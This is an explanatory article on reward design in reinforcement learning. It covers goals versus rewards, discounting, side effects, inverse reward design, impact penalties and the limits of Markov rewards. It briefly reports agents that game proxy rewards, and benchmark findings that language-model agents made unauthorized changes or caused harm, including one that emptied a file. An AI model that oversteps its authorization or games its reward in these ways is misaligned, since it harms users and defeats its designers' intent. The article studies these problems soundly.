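# Goals and reward functions: how reward design specifies the means as well as the ends

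## What a goal says and what a reward function says

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives at every step, and the reward function is the rule that produces it. A reward function is different from a goal, although engineers who train robots and language models this way commonly call it the agent's goal. A goal specifies which states of the world count as success and leaves open how to reach them. A reward function assigns a number to each state, or to each action in a state, while the agent is still acting, so it also ranks the ways of reaching the goal, whether or not its designer intended this.

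Suppose a robot must carry a parcel across a room to a door. On the short route it would knock over and break a vase, and a longer route goes around the vase. Most people who ask for the parcel would want the robot to take the longer route but wouldn't think to say so. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses a similar example, in which a robot moves a box across a room with a vase of water in its path.

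### Goals in classical planning

The simplest definition of a goal comes from classical planning, the part of artificial intelligence that works out sequences of actions in advance. It assumes a world with one actor, no chance events, and nothing hidden from view. *Deterministic Representation and Acting* (Nau, 2025), a set of lecture slides for a planning textbook, describes a state of such a world as a list of facts, such as where each robot and container is. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can take it, and effects, which change some of the facts. For example, a robot can pick up a container only if it is carrying nothing and is in the same place as the container.

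A goal is a set of facts that must hold at the end, and it may also list facts that must not hold. A plan is a sequence of actions, and it solves the problem if it leads from the initial state to a state that satisfies the goal. In one of Nau's examples, the goal is a single fact, that a particular container is at a particular loading dock. The robot starts at the neighbouring dock with the container on board, so two actions are enough, moving to the right dock and putting the container down. A plan in which the robot takes a detour before putting the container down at the right dock is also a solution.

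For the parcel robot the goal is "the parcel is at the door", and both routes satisfy it. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, describe a goal as a partial specification of the end state, and this goal leaves out the vase. The designer can add a second fact, "the vase is whole", which rules out the short route. But this condition applies only to the final state, so a robot with glue and enough time could break the vase, mend it and still satisfy the goal.

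A planner can rank solutions, but it does so by action costs, which are specified separately from the goal. Nau's definition allows a cost for each action, in money, time or anything else, and the optimal solution is the one with the lowest total. If no costs are stated, each action costs 1 and the shortest plan is optimal. A planner with those default costs would send the robot through the vase, because both routes reach the goal and that one is shorter. An engineer can change the costs without changing the goal, whereas a reward function combines the two in one number.

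### Rewards, returns and policies

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the standard textbook of the field, describes the learning problem as a Markov decision process. This has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule giving the probability of each next state and reward, given the present state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain whatever matters from the past. For the parcel robot, a state could record where the robot is, whether it holds the parcel and whether the vase is whole. The actions could be a step in each of four directions and putting the parcel down. Unlike a classical planning problem, the process can include chance, such as a wheel that sometimes slips.

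The simplest reward function for this robot gives 1 when it puts the parcel down at the door and 0 at every other step. A designer could add a negative reward for breaking the vase. Because the reward is always a single number, the designer has to decide how much each thing they care about counts relative to the others. Sutton and Barto describe an office robot that collects empty drink cans. It receives 1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it, so one rescue cancels three cans. The goal "collect cans and do not run flat" doesn't specify how many cans a rescue should cancel, so whoever turns it into a reward function has to choose.

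The return is the sum of the rewards over time. Usually later rewards count for less. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1, and each further step of delay multiplies a reward by it once more:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives at the third step adds 0.81 to the return. With γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1 distant rewards count almost in full. Discounting is used partly because the rewards in a task that never ends can add up to infinity, whereas with γ below 1 the sum stays finite. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. But discounting also makes an early delivery worth more than a late one, even if the designer chose γ only to keep the sum finite.

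In one of the exercises in Sutton and Barto's textbook, a robot gets a reward of 1 for escaping from a maze and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. After a while it shows no improvement, and Sutton and Barto ask the student what has gone wrong. The natural answer is that every escape brings the same return, however long it takes, so the robot gains nothing by finding a quicker way out. Elsewhere they mention the more usual reward for mazes, which has the same goal but favours speed by giving −1 for every step before the escape.

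A policy is a rule that specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. Unlike a plan, which is one sequence of actions from one starting point, a policy also covers the states the robot might reach after somebody pushes it aside.

The value function gives the return that an agent can expect from a state onward if it follows a given policy. The value of a state equals the next reward plus γ times the value of the state that follows, averaged over the possible outcomes. Reward and value can differ greatly. The spot just in front of the door brings the parcel robot no reward, yet its value is high because delivery is one step away. In a small grid world from Sutton and Barto, any move from square A brings a reward of 10 and takes the agent to the edge of the grid, where it is likely to bump into the wall and receive a reward of −1 per bump. Any move from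 square B brings only 5 but takes the agent to a better position. If the agent moves at random and γ is 0.9, square A has a value of 8.8, less than its reward, and square B has a value of 5.3, slightly more than its reward.

An optimal policy is one whose expected return from every state is at least as high as that of any other policy. If the states and actions are finite in number, at least one optimal policy exists, and there may be several. Which policies are optimal depends on the environment, the reward function and γ.

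Agents can look for a good policy in two broad ways. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent has, or learns, a model of the environment that predicts what each action leads to, and uses it to plan. A parcel robot with an accurate model could work out that the short route would break vases without ever taking it. In model-free reinforcement learning, the agent has no such model and adjusts its policy or its estimates of value directly from the rewards it has experienced. A model-free robot would learn to avoid the short route only by breaking vases, and only if the reward function penalizes this.

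### Ends, means and the reward hypothesis

A terminal goal, or end, is something a person or an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal, or means, is something they want because it leads to a terminal goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) illustrates the difference with an AI assistant that sees a woman, Alice, choose vegetables over ice cream. The assistant cannot tell from this choice alone whether she likes vegetables better or dislikes them and eats them for her health. In the first case it should cook vegetables more often, and in the second it should look for a healthier ice cream.

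Marklund and his co-authors relate this to reward and value. The reward function they treat as the true one expresses terminal goals. States that matter only as a means, like the spot in front of the door, have a high value under it but bring no reward themselves. Keeping the vase unbroken does nothing for the delivery, but its owner wants it whole for its own sake, so it belongs with the ends even though nobody would list it when describing the job.

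Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 that a reward function can express every end, a claim now known as the reward hypothesis. He wrote that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought ..." maximizing the "expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", the reward. The hypothesis is widely influential but disputed. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, count it as one of the three dogmas. Davidson and Gureckis (2024), in *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning*, find it insufficient both for people who specify goals to machines and for agents that set their own tasks. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out which conditions a set of preferences must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without affirming or rejecting it.

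Even if the hypothesis is true, it helps a designer only modestly. It implies that some reward function expresses the goal, but not that the one the designer has written does.

Sutton and Barto's rule for that practical problem is that the reward signal should convey to the agent "what you want it to achieve, not how you want it achieved". In their example, a program that learns chess should get a reward only for winning. If it also got a reward for taking pieces or controlling the centre, it might find a way to collect those rewards and still lose the game. They suggest that a designer who knows something about good chess can put that knowledge in the agent's initial policy or value function. Such hints can speed up learning, and later experience can override them, whereas a reward for captured pieces stays in force however much the program learns.

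Russell and Norvig give similar advice in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence. An agent's "performance measure" is a score for the sequence of states it brings about, and they recommend basing it on what one wants in the environment rather than on how one thinks the agent should behave. If a vacuum cleaner is scored by the amount of dirt it picks up in an eight-hour shift, its best strategy is to clean up the dirt, dump it on the floor and clean it up again. Russell and Norvig suggest instead giving a point for each clean square at each moment, perhaps with a penalty for electricity and noise.

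That last clause seems to conflict with the slogan, because electricity and noise concern how the machine cleans. It could leave the floor spotless while using a lot of electricity and making a lot of noise. Sutton and Barto also include penalties of this kind. Their maze robot loses a point for every step, and in another example a robot arm that picks up objects incurs a small penalty for jerky movement. None of this breaks the rule if "what you want" covers everything the designer cares about for its own sake, including quiet and smooth motion. The rule excludes rewarding the designer's theory of how to succeed. A reward for capturing pieces would break it, because players want captures only as a means to winning.

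On this reading of the rule, designers should reward terminal goals and leave instrumental ones to the learner, but they can still include preferences about how the agent acts in the reward function. A penalty for breaking the vase is part of what the owner of the room wants, not a hint about how to deliver parcels, so a designer who leaves it out to specify only the "what" has misapplied the rule.

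It is not always easy to tell whether a reward is for the end or for a means to it. Sutton and Barto also mention, without objection, researchers who taught a robot to walk by rewarding it in proportion to its forward motion. Forward motion is close to the end if the researchers wanted the robot to get somewhere. But if they wanted it to walk, forward motion is a proxy reward, meaning the reward function in use rather than the one that would express what the designer wants. A robot that fell forward or slid on its belly would also earn some of that reward.

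### Three things called a goal

Much confusion in this area comes from using the word "goal" for three things: what the designer wants, what the reward function scores, and what the trained agent pursues. In the parcel example, the designer wants the parcel at the door and the room otherwise unchanged. The reward function, in its simplest form, scores deliveries. To find out what the robot pursues after training, one has to observe its behaviour.

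Bowling and colleagues make part of this separation formally. They first consider the case where the agent that maximizes reward also holds the preferences. They then consider a situation they say is often found in practice, where a designer holds the preferences and a separate agent learns. Someone then has to translate the preferences into a reward function. Rani and colleagues tested how well people without AI expertise can do this in simple tasks with simple interfaces. The participants specified reward functions about as accurately as goals, which surprised the researchers, but the participants overwhelmingly preferred to use goals.

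Rani and colleagues call a specification correct for a desired behaviour if that behaviour is among the optimal ones. This is a weak requirement, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal and is therefore correct for any behaviour. They therefore call a specification underspecified if it also makes other behaviours optimal.

There is also a gap between the reward function and the trained agent, which is easier to see if we distinguish a success metric from a target state. A success metric is a quantity that grades how well things are going, while a target state is a state of the world toward which an agent's actions steer. The reward function is a success metric. Training uses it to change the policy, and the resulting policy steers toward some states and away from others. Sutton and Barto write that the agent's sole objective is to maximize its total reward over the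 long run. This fairly describes the problem the learner faces, but it doesn't establish what any particular policy does after training, when the policy can run without anyone computing a reward.

If the door was in the east wall in every training run, a robot that learned "take the parcel to the east wall" would have earned as much reward as one that learned "take the parcel to the door". The two robots would behave differently if the door were in the north wall, even though the same reward function trained both. An agent's terminal and instrumental goals are both target states. They make most sense for an agent that plans, because a robot that only looks up an action for each position has no separate means and ends.

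The two gaps need different fixes. A robot that breaks the vase because the reward function omits it still scores well on that function. The fault lies in what the designer wrote, and adding a penalty for breaking the vase would help. A robot that carries the parcel to a blank stretch of wall fails by both the designer's standard and the reward function, so the designer would do better to train it in rooms with doors in different places than to change the reward function.

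This leaves three questions for anyone who has to write a reward function for a goal. What does the reward function add to the goal, beyond the condition for success? Does it prescribe the agent's behaviour, or does it leave the agent free in ways that matter? And does the answer depend on the learner, so that the designer could take less care with a model-free method, which learns by trial and error?

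## How a reward function ranks different ways of reaching the same goal

The simplest way to turn a goal into a reward function is to give the agent a positive reward for ending the task in a state that satisfies the goal, and zero at every other step. Rani and colleagues do this for classical planning problems by adding an exit action, which the agent can take in any state to end the task. The agent gets the reward if it takes this action while the goal holds. The reward is the same for every route to the goal, but each step of delay multiplies it by the discount factor γ, so the agent gets the highest return by reaching the goal in as few steps as possible.

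Rani and colleagues define an optimal plan as the shortest one, so under their definition the conversion keeps the planner's existing ranking. But the ranking now comes from γ instead of separate action costs.

When the goal consists of several facts, the conversion formula gives a separate reward for each fact that holds when the agent exits, so the agent can collect part of the reward without achieving the whole goal. Suppose the goal is "the parcel is at the door and the vase is whole", each fact is worth 1, and γ is 0.9. The vase is whole at the start, so the robot can exit at once for a return of 1. If it first carries the parcel around the vase in six steps, it gets 2 × 0.9⁶ = 1.06. If the route were one step longer, it would get only 0.96, and exiting at once would give a higher return. Giving a single reward only when all the facts hold removes this problem.

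### Discounting as a preference for speed

For the parcel robot, we can leave out the exit action and give a reward of 1 on the step that puts the parcel down at the door. Say the short route takes 4 steps and breaks the vase on the second, while the route around the vase takes 6. With γ = 0.9, the short route has a return of 0.9³ = 0.729 and the longer one 0.9⁵ = 0.590. Both routes satisfy the goal, but the reward function ranks the one that breaks the vase higher, by 0.139.

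A designer who notices this can add a penalty for breaking the vase. At γ = 0.9, a penalty on the second step is multiplied by 0.9, so it changes the robot's choice only if it is larger than about 0.154. A penalty of 0.1 makes breaking the vase less rewarding, but the optimal policy still breaks it. With γ = 0.99, the two returns are 0.970 and 0.951, so any penalty above about 0.020 is enough. If the robot reached the vase on the third step instead of the second, the penalty at γ = 0.9 would have to exceed 0.171, because discounting shrinks later penalties more.

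When γ is closer to 1, a small penalty is enough, but some penalty is still needed. Without one, the short route still earns slightly more at γ = 0.9999, so an optimal policy takes it. The two routes tie only when γ is exactly 1.

In a deterministic world, discounting affects only how successful routes rank against each other. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that maximizing discounted value among successful policies in this setting is the same as minimizing the number of steps. Failure has a value of 0 and success has a positive value however late it comes, so discounting never makes a quick failure better than a slow success.

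### Speed against the chance of success

When outcomes are uncertain, discounting can also favor a route that is less likely to reach the goal. Suppose the robot can take a 3-step route across a slippery floor, on which it delivers the parcel with probability 0.6, or a 10-step route on which it always does. Someone who cares only about the goal would pick the 10-step route. With γ = 0.9, however, the slippery route has an expected return of 0.6 × 0.9² = 0.486, and the certain one only 0.9⁹ = 0.387. The optimal policy therefore takes the slippery route, which saves seven steps but fails four times in ten. The certain route becomes optimal when γ⁷ exceeds 0.6, which happens when γ is above about 0.93.

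We can read 1 − γ as the chance that someone cancels the job after each step. An undiscounted robot facing a 10% chance of cancellation after every step would sensibly rank the routes the same way, because it would usually not get to finish the long one. If nobody ever cancels deliveries, the discounted robot has no such reason to hurry, but it still ranks the routes this way.

A designer could choose a γ close to 1. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) supports this for tasks of limited length that end in either success or failure. In these tasks, policies that stay optimal for every γ close enough to 1 maximize the probability of success and, among the policies that do so, have the shortest average length. How close γ must be to 1 depends on the environment. If the slippery route worked 99% of the time, γ would have to be above about 0.9986 for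 the certain route to score higher.

A designer can also treat reaching the goal and reducing cost separately. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (2021) considers only the policies that reach the target with the highest possible probability, and minimizes discounted cost among them. This keeps reaching the target ahead of reducing cost for any discount factor γ, though sometimes no optimal policy exists. If a robot can wait at zero cost before a step that has a cost, each extra step of waiting lowers the discounted cost, but a robot that waits forever never reaches the target.

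The discount factor γ doesn't determine the preferences by itself either. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) shows that for any reward function and discount factor, one can construct a second reward function that has the same optimal policies under a different discount factor. So a designer who has to change γ can in principle keep the old preferences by also changing the rewards. But the construction keeps the optimal value of every state the same, and a designer usually doesn't know those values before solving the problem.

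Penalties depend on the environment in a similar way. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, describe an agent that should reach a goal without ever touching a bad state, such as bumping into a table. The agent can choose between two actions. The first leads through a bad state for one step and then to the goal. The second usually leads to the goal without touching a bad state, but with some probability it traps the agent in one forever. The second action is always the right choice, because the first can't reach the goal without touching a bad state.

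They set γ to 0.8, the reward for the goal to 1, and the penalty for each step in a bad state to r. If the probability of slipping is 0.1, any r above 0.16 makes the second action optimal. If it is 0.3, no value of r does. Being stuck forever carries a total discounted penalty of r/(1 − 0.8) = 5r, so a 30% chance of it gives an expected penalty of 1.5r, which is more than the certain penalty of r for the first action. Raising r therefore makes the second action, which is the right one, look even worse.

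The penalty applies to every visit to a bad state, but the designer cares only whether the agent visits one at all. Littman and colleagues solve this problem by adding a memory of whether the agent has already visited a bad state. If the penalty applied only to the first visit, an r above about 0.34 would be enough even with a slip probability of 0.3.

### A cost for every step

A designer can penalize the time before arrival instead of rewarding arrival. *An agent design with goal reaching guarantees for enhancement of learning* (2024) describes a common form, with a reward of zero at the target and a negative reward everywhere else. If every step has a reward of −1 and there is no discounting, the robot's short route has a return of −4 and the long one −6. The vase penalty then has to exceed 2, wherever on the route the vase stands. This threshold is easier to interpret than 0.154 because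 it is measured in steps.

With discounting, a penalty for each step and a reward for arrival can express the same preference. If the penalty is 1 per step, the return is −(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) for a delivery after n steps and −1/(1 − γ) for a robot that gets stuck and never delivers. With γ = 0.9, these returns are −10 + 10γⁿ and −10. Apart from the constants, they match the returns from an arrival reward, so the two reward functions rank all the routes the same way, including the slippery one.

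They no longer agree if a failure ends the task, for instance because the robot falls down the stairs and breaks. The step penalties stop at the failure, so without discounting the slippery route is penalized for 3 steps whether or not the parcel arrives, and the certain route for 10. The slippery route would rank higher even if it never worked. Adding a reward for arrival fixes this, but the designer must again decide how many steps a delivery is worth. If delivery earns 1 and each step subtracts k, the certain route ranks higher only when k is below about 0.057.

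### What the reward function leaves out

A goal can leave open what should happen to the vase, but a reward function that doesn't mention the vase gives it a weight of zero, so breaking it doesn't change the reward. An agent that maximizes the return will therefore break the vase, or give up anything else with zero weight, for even the smallest gain in something with a positive weight.

Amodei and colleagues call the resulting damage a negative side effect. A designer who thinks of the vase can penalize breaking it, but a robot could damage many other things in the room, such as the walls and electrical sockets, and it may not be feasible to list them all. They also expect side effects to be bad on average, because people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves and an unplanned change is more likely to make those surroundings worse than better.

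Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model this concern mathematically. They describe the world by a set of attributes, all of which a person values, and give a robot a proxy that includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but the attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum value. Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. Otherwise the robot could score higher by lowering an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes.

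That may be harmless if the floors are high. Under the second theorem, it is harmful when, roughly, changing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any level of utility, optimizing an incomplete proxy eventually takes the person below that level, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Diminishing returns help produce this condition, because each further unit of what the proxy mentions adds less utility, until it is no longer worth what is given up to get it.

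Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, so the best mix has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy reward includes only revenue and engagement quality, and no attribute can fall below zero, the system ends up with about 7.1 of each of those two and none of the others, for a total of about 14.1. In their simulation, total value rose at first and then fell, so a designer who checked early would have seen an improvement.

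The theorems assume a proxy that always increases with the amount of each thing it measures, and a robot that keeps optimizing. The parcel robot is a milder case because it can earn no more reward after the delivery, so it breaks a vase only when doing so saves time.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, derive a lower bound on the information a designer would need to list everything that matters. The bound applies when the reward depends only on outcomes and the agent is capable enough to find the best policy. It is the product of two factors. The first grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. The second is large when any particular outcome is unlikely to be attainable, because the designer then has to specify many alternatives. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that one outcome might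 take terabytes to describe and that the designer might need to describe millions or billions of outcomes.

How alarming this is depends on the numbers used in the formula. Suppose the maximum score is 1, the threshold for safety is 0.5, an agent with an arbitrary reward function would be expected to score about 0.001, and even the most attainable outcome can be reached only one time in a million. The formula then gives only about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. The proof also assumes that the value of one outcome carries no information about the value of another. An extension allows outcomes within a group to share a value, but still assumes that the value of one group carries no information about the value of another. Real preferences have more structure than that, since someone who minds one broken vase probably minds other breakages.

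*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests whether language model agents can reach a goal without making changes the user didn't authorize. It covers 201 tasks with emails, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a condition on the final state and a separate list of authorized changes. For example, when a user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, commenting on the linked internal ticket is unauthorized. Across 11 models, 15.2% of all runs and 12.8% of the runs that met the goal included an unauthorized change. The second figure is somewhat inflated because some requests are ambiguous, and the agent should respond to them with a question. The goal condition for these tasks is empty, so every run meets it. On the unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of the runs that met the goal included an unauthorized change.

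*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap for coding agents, which completed 95% of 150 tasks but only 37% without causing the specific harm being tested for. In one task, the user wants a script that appends one file to another and can run repeatedly without adding the same text twice. An agent did this by emptying the second file. These percentages don't show how often such harm occurs in ordinary use, because Chen and colleagues kept only tasks on which some weaker agent had already succeeded and caused harm.

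Neither benchmark shows which rewards the models received in training, so they don't establish that omissions in a reward function caused the damage. They do show that a check of the requested result would give these runs full marks, so a reward based on such a check would not discourage the side effects.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

One remedy is to change how the agent interprets the reward function. In inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, introduced, the agent treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environments they have in mind. Formally, the probability that a designer with a certain true reward function writes a certain proxy is proportional to

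exp(β × expected true return of the behaviour that the proxy produces in the training environment)

where β expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. With Bayes' rule the agent can turn this around and calculate how probable each true reward function is, given the proxy and the training environment.

Suppose the designer tested the parcel robot only in rooms without vases. In those rooms, the robot would have behaved the same whether or not its reward function included a heavy penalty for breaking vases. The lack of a penalty in the written reward is therefore no evidence that the designer doesn't want one, and the robot should be unsure how heavily to penalise breaking a vase.

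Uncertainty about the reward doesn't by itself make the robot careful. If breaking the vase is worth −1, 0 or +1 with equal probability, the average is 0, and a robot that maximizes the expected return still takes the short route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the agent plan for the worst case among the plausible reward functions. Here the worst case is a penalty of 1, which makes the short route worth 0.729 − 0.9 = −0.171, so the robot goes around. Alternatively, the agent could start by assuming that unplanned changes are more often bad than good, as Amodei and colleagues had suggested, which would make the average negative.

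The experiments used a grid world with grass, dirt and a target. Lava appeared only after the designer had written the reward. Agents that took that reward literally often walked through the lava, while those that used inverse reward design mostly avoided it. Inverse reward design also worked when the agents had no label for lava and saw only 50 numbers describing each square. Both kinds of agent did worse when the designer had defined the reward on the output of a classifier trained only on the three original terrains. The literal agents did worse because the classifier sometimes misclassified lava as the target. Inverse reward design had a harder inference to make, because the behaviour it reasoned from was planned on the classified terrain rather than the raw numbers.

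With this method, the agent plans for the worst case, so it also avoids unfamiliar things that are good. The agent must solve planning problems during the inference, and the experiments used only reward functions that are weighted sums of features. If the true reward function is not close to any of the candidates, the inference cannot find it.

Inverse reward design is also limited by its assumption that the designer is competent. If a vase stood in the training room and the designer overlooked it, the written reward would have led the robot through it during training. A competent designer who cared about the vase would have been unlikely to write such a reward, so the agent would conclude that the designer probably doesn't care about it. The method therefore helps with things that were absent when the designer wrote the reward function, but it can mislead the agent about things that were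 present and overlooked.

Asking the designer for more evidence can reduce this risk. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward function for each of several environments, and the robot infers the true one from all of them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects an existing reward function using human choices between the behaviour it produces and the behaviour of a reference policy. A person can then see the broken vase and object to it, even if they hadn't thought of it in advance.

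### Penalizing impact

The other main remedy is a general penalty for changing the world, which would cover the vase without mentioning it. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the form that most proposals share:

reward = specified reward − λ × (deviation of the current state from a baseline state)

The designer has to choose the baseline, the measure of deviation and the scale λ, and each choice can go wrong.

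If the baseline is the state in which the robot started, the robot is penalized for every difference from that state, so it has a reason to prevent changes that people make. A better baseline is the state the world would be in if the robot had done nothing since the start. Lindner and colleagues discuss a robot that gets a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls off the end. Without the robot the vase would have broken, so under this baseline an unbroken vase counts as a deviation. After collecting its reward, the robot can reduce the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

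To prevent this, the reward function can compare each action with doing nothing for just that step. The robot then has no reason to undo its work, but it also has no reason to clean up after itself. If it opens the front door on its way out and the wind would knock over a vase, it receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door and gains nothing by closing it. Doing nothing also isn't always safe, since a car on a motorway will probably crash if its driver does nothing.

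*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) proposes measuring deviation by counting the states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach. In the parcel world, half of all states contain a whole vase. Breaking the vase puts all of these out of reach, a deviation of 0.5, whereas walking across the room adds no deviation because the robot can walk back. If the penalty applies only once, when the vase breaks, λ has to exceed about 0.31 at γ = 0.9 for the robot to go around the vase. *Low impact agency* (2023) shows that attainable utility, another well-known measure, has the same structure. It replaces the reachability of states with the agent's ability to earn various other rewards, and counts gains in that ability as well as losses.

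These measures don't account for how much people value things. A paper cup that the robot could crush would also divide the states into halves, so crushing it would bring the same penalty as breaking a valuable vase. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) adds that such penalties preserve only the agent's own options. A robot that leaves the parcel where it blocks the door for everyone else gets no penalty if it can move the parcel at any time, because it has lost no options.

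The penalty scale λ is hardest to set where small actions have large and unpredictable consequences, because almost anything the robot does leads to a state far from the baseline. A high λ stops the robot from doing anything, and a λ low enough to let it work may be too low to prevent real damage.

Saisubramanian and colleagues avoid having to choose λ. Their agent learns a separate penalty for side effects from feedback and is given a slack, an amount of task performance that it may give up to reduce them. At γ = 0.9, the detour reduces the parcel robot's task performance by 0.139, so the robot would save the vase with a slack of 0.15 but not with 0.10. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* reverses the priority by treating the limit on harm as a constraint instead of a penalty. The agent first rules out unacceptable harm, then pursues its task within the remaining options.

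*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) points out that some side effects are unavoidable. If every route to a delivery point crosses a rug, a robot pushing a box there may dirty the rug whichever route it takes. A strict ban on dirtying the rug would then forbid the delivery, so the designer has to decide how much dirt to accept to get the box delivered.

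## What a reward function can and cannot prescribe

A reward function can control an agent's behaviour completely, partly or not at all. A constant reward gives no control if the parcel robot receives 1 at every step of a task that never ends, because the robot earns the same return whether it delivers the parcel, smashes the vase or stands still.

At the other extreme, a designer can choose a policy in advance and give a reward of 1 for each action the policy would take and 0 for any other. With γ = 0.9, a robot that follows the policy forever has a return of 10. If it departs on its first step, it gets 0 for that step and at most 9 from the later ones. The same is true from any other state, so the chosen policy is the only optimal one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) note in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that any desired behaviour is optimal under some reward function.

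Rewarding the prescribed actions with 1 and all others with 0 can fail if the task ends on delivery. Suppose the chosen policy takes the six-step route around the vase, for a return of 4.69. A robot that steps forward from the first square, steps back and repeats this forever collects 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, for a higher return of 5.26, and never delivers anything. Giving 0 for the prescribed actions and −1 for all others fixes this. No reward function can make a policy that tosses a coin between two actions the only optimal one, because if the mixture is optimal, both actions must be equally good, and always choosing the same one is optimal too.

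A reward function can be a complete set of instructions, but to write one this way, the designer must already know the right action in every state, which leaves nothing for the robot to find out. Bowling and colleagues raise a similar objection to defining goals by behaviour. They argue that the agent's computation would then only carry out the defining policy or express it in another form.

Most reward functions lie between the two extremes. Suppose the room has no vase, the door is three squares east and three squares north, and delivery earns a reward of 1 with γ below 1. Twenty routes reach the door in six steps, and all of them are optimal. If the designer also penalizes stepping on a rug that covers the square just east of the start, ten of these routes remain optimal, and the reward function does not determine which one the robot takes.

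A reward function also ranks the policies that are not optimal, but reward functions cannot produce every possible ranking. Skalse and colleagues examined a world with two states and two actions, which has four deterministic policies. There are 24 ways to order four policies from worst to best, and reward functions can produce only 12 of them.

### Tasks that no reward function expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks a designer can convey through a Markov reward, meaning one that depends only on the present step and not on what happened before it. They considered three kinds of task:

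- a set of acceptable policies, which should all be optimal while every other policy is worse
- an ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked
- an ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. An example is "safely reach the goal in under thirty steps, or just get to the subgoal in under twenty".

They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. In their simplest example, a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, but it can be any direction.

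A robot on a two-by-two grid can start in any square and stays put if it moves into a wall. With four squares and four directions, there are 4⁴ = 256 deterministic policies, and only four are acceptable: always north, always east, always south and always west. If a reward function makes all four optimal from every starting square, then every direction must be a best action in every square. Any policy, including one that goes east from one square and north from the next, therefore takes a best action at each step, so all 256 are optimal.

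A reward function also can't give the four acceptable policies different returns while ranking each of them above the other 252. Suppose "always east" has the highest return and "always north" a lower one. Any policy that is not optimal can be improved by changing its action in some single state. So there is a square where changing the robot's direction turns "always north" into a policy with a higher return, and that policy is not one of the four.

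A Markov reward cannot express this task because the right action in one square depends on what the robot does in the others, which the reward cannot take into account. Abel and colleagues reduce the problem to two states and two actions, where the agent must choose a different action in each state. No choice of γ or of how actions lead from state to state makes this version expressible.

They also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function for a known environment or establishes that none exists. When the task is a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm compares them with their neighbours, which are unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. It first computes the expected number of times each of these policies takes each action in each state, with later times discounted. A policy's return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the unknown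 reward for that action in that state. Because the returns are weighted sums of the rewards, linear programming can find the rewards that give all acceptable policies the same return and make it exceed every neighbour's return by the largest possible margin. If that margin is zero, no reward function expresses the task.

Checking the neighbours is enough because a series of single-state improvements can turn any unacceptable policy into an optimal one, and that series must pass through a neighbour. In the grid example, the algorithm would compare the four policies with 48 neighbours instead of all 252 others and find a margin of zero.

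Abel and colleagues also ran the algorithm on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the share was larger when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. The grid task is therefore not an isolated case, but because designers don't choose tasks at random, these results don't show how often they will run into the problem.

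In another experiment, a robot had to reach a flag on a grid without entering a fire, and its moves went sideways 35% of the time. The acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Next to the fire, the robot had to aim at a right angle to the direction it needed to go and rely on slipping to make progress. A reward of 1 for the flag and −1 for the fire did not quite produce this behaviour. The algorithm's reward function did, and the robot learned the behaviour quickly, which is unsurprising because the designed reward contained much more information about how to behave.

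The designer also needs to know which environment the agent will act in. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even when no single reward function expresses it in all of them.

### Which preferences fit a reward function

Bowling and colleagues start with preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. Such a preference fits a Markov reward exactly when it satisfies five axioms. The first four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice.

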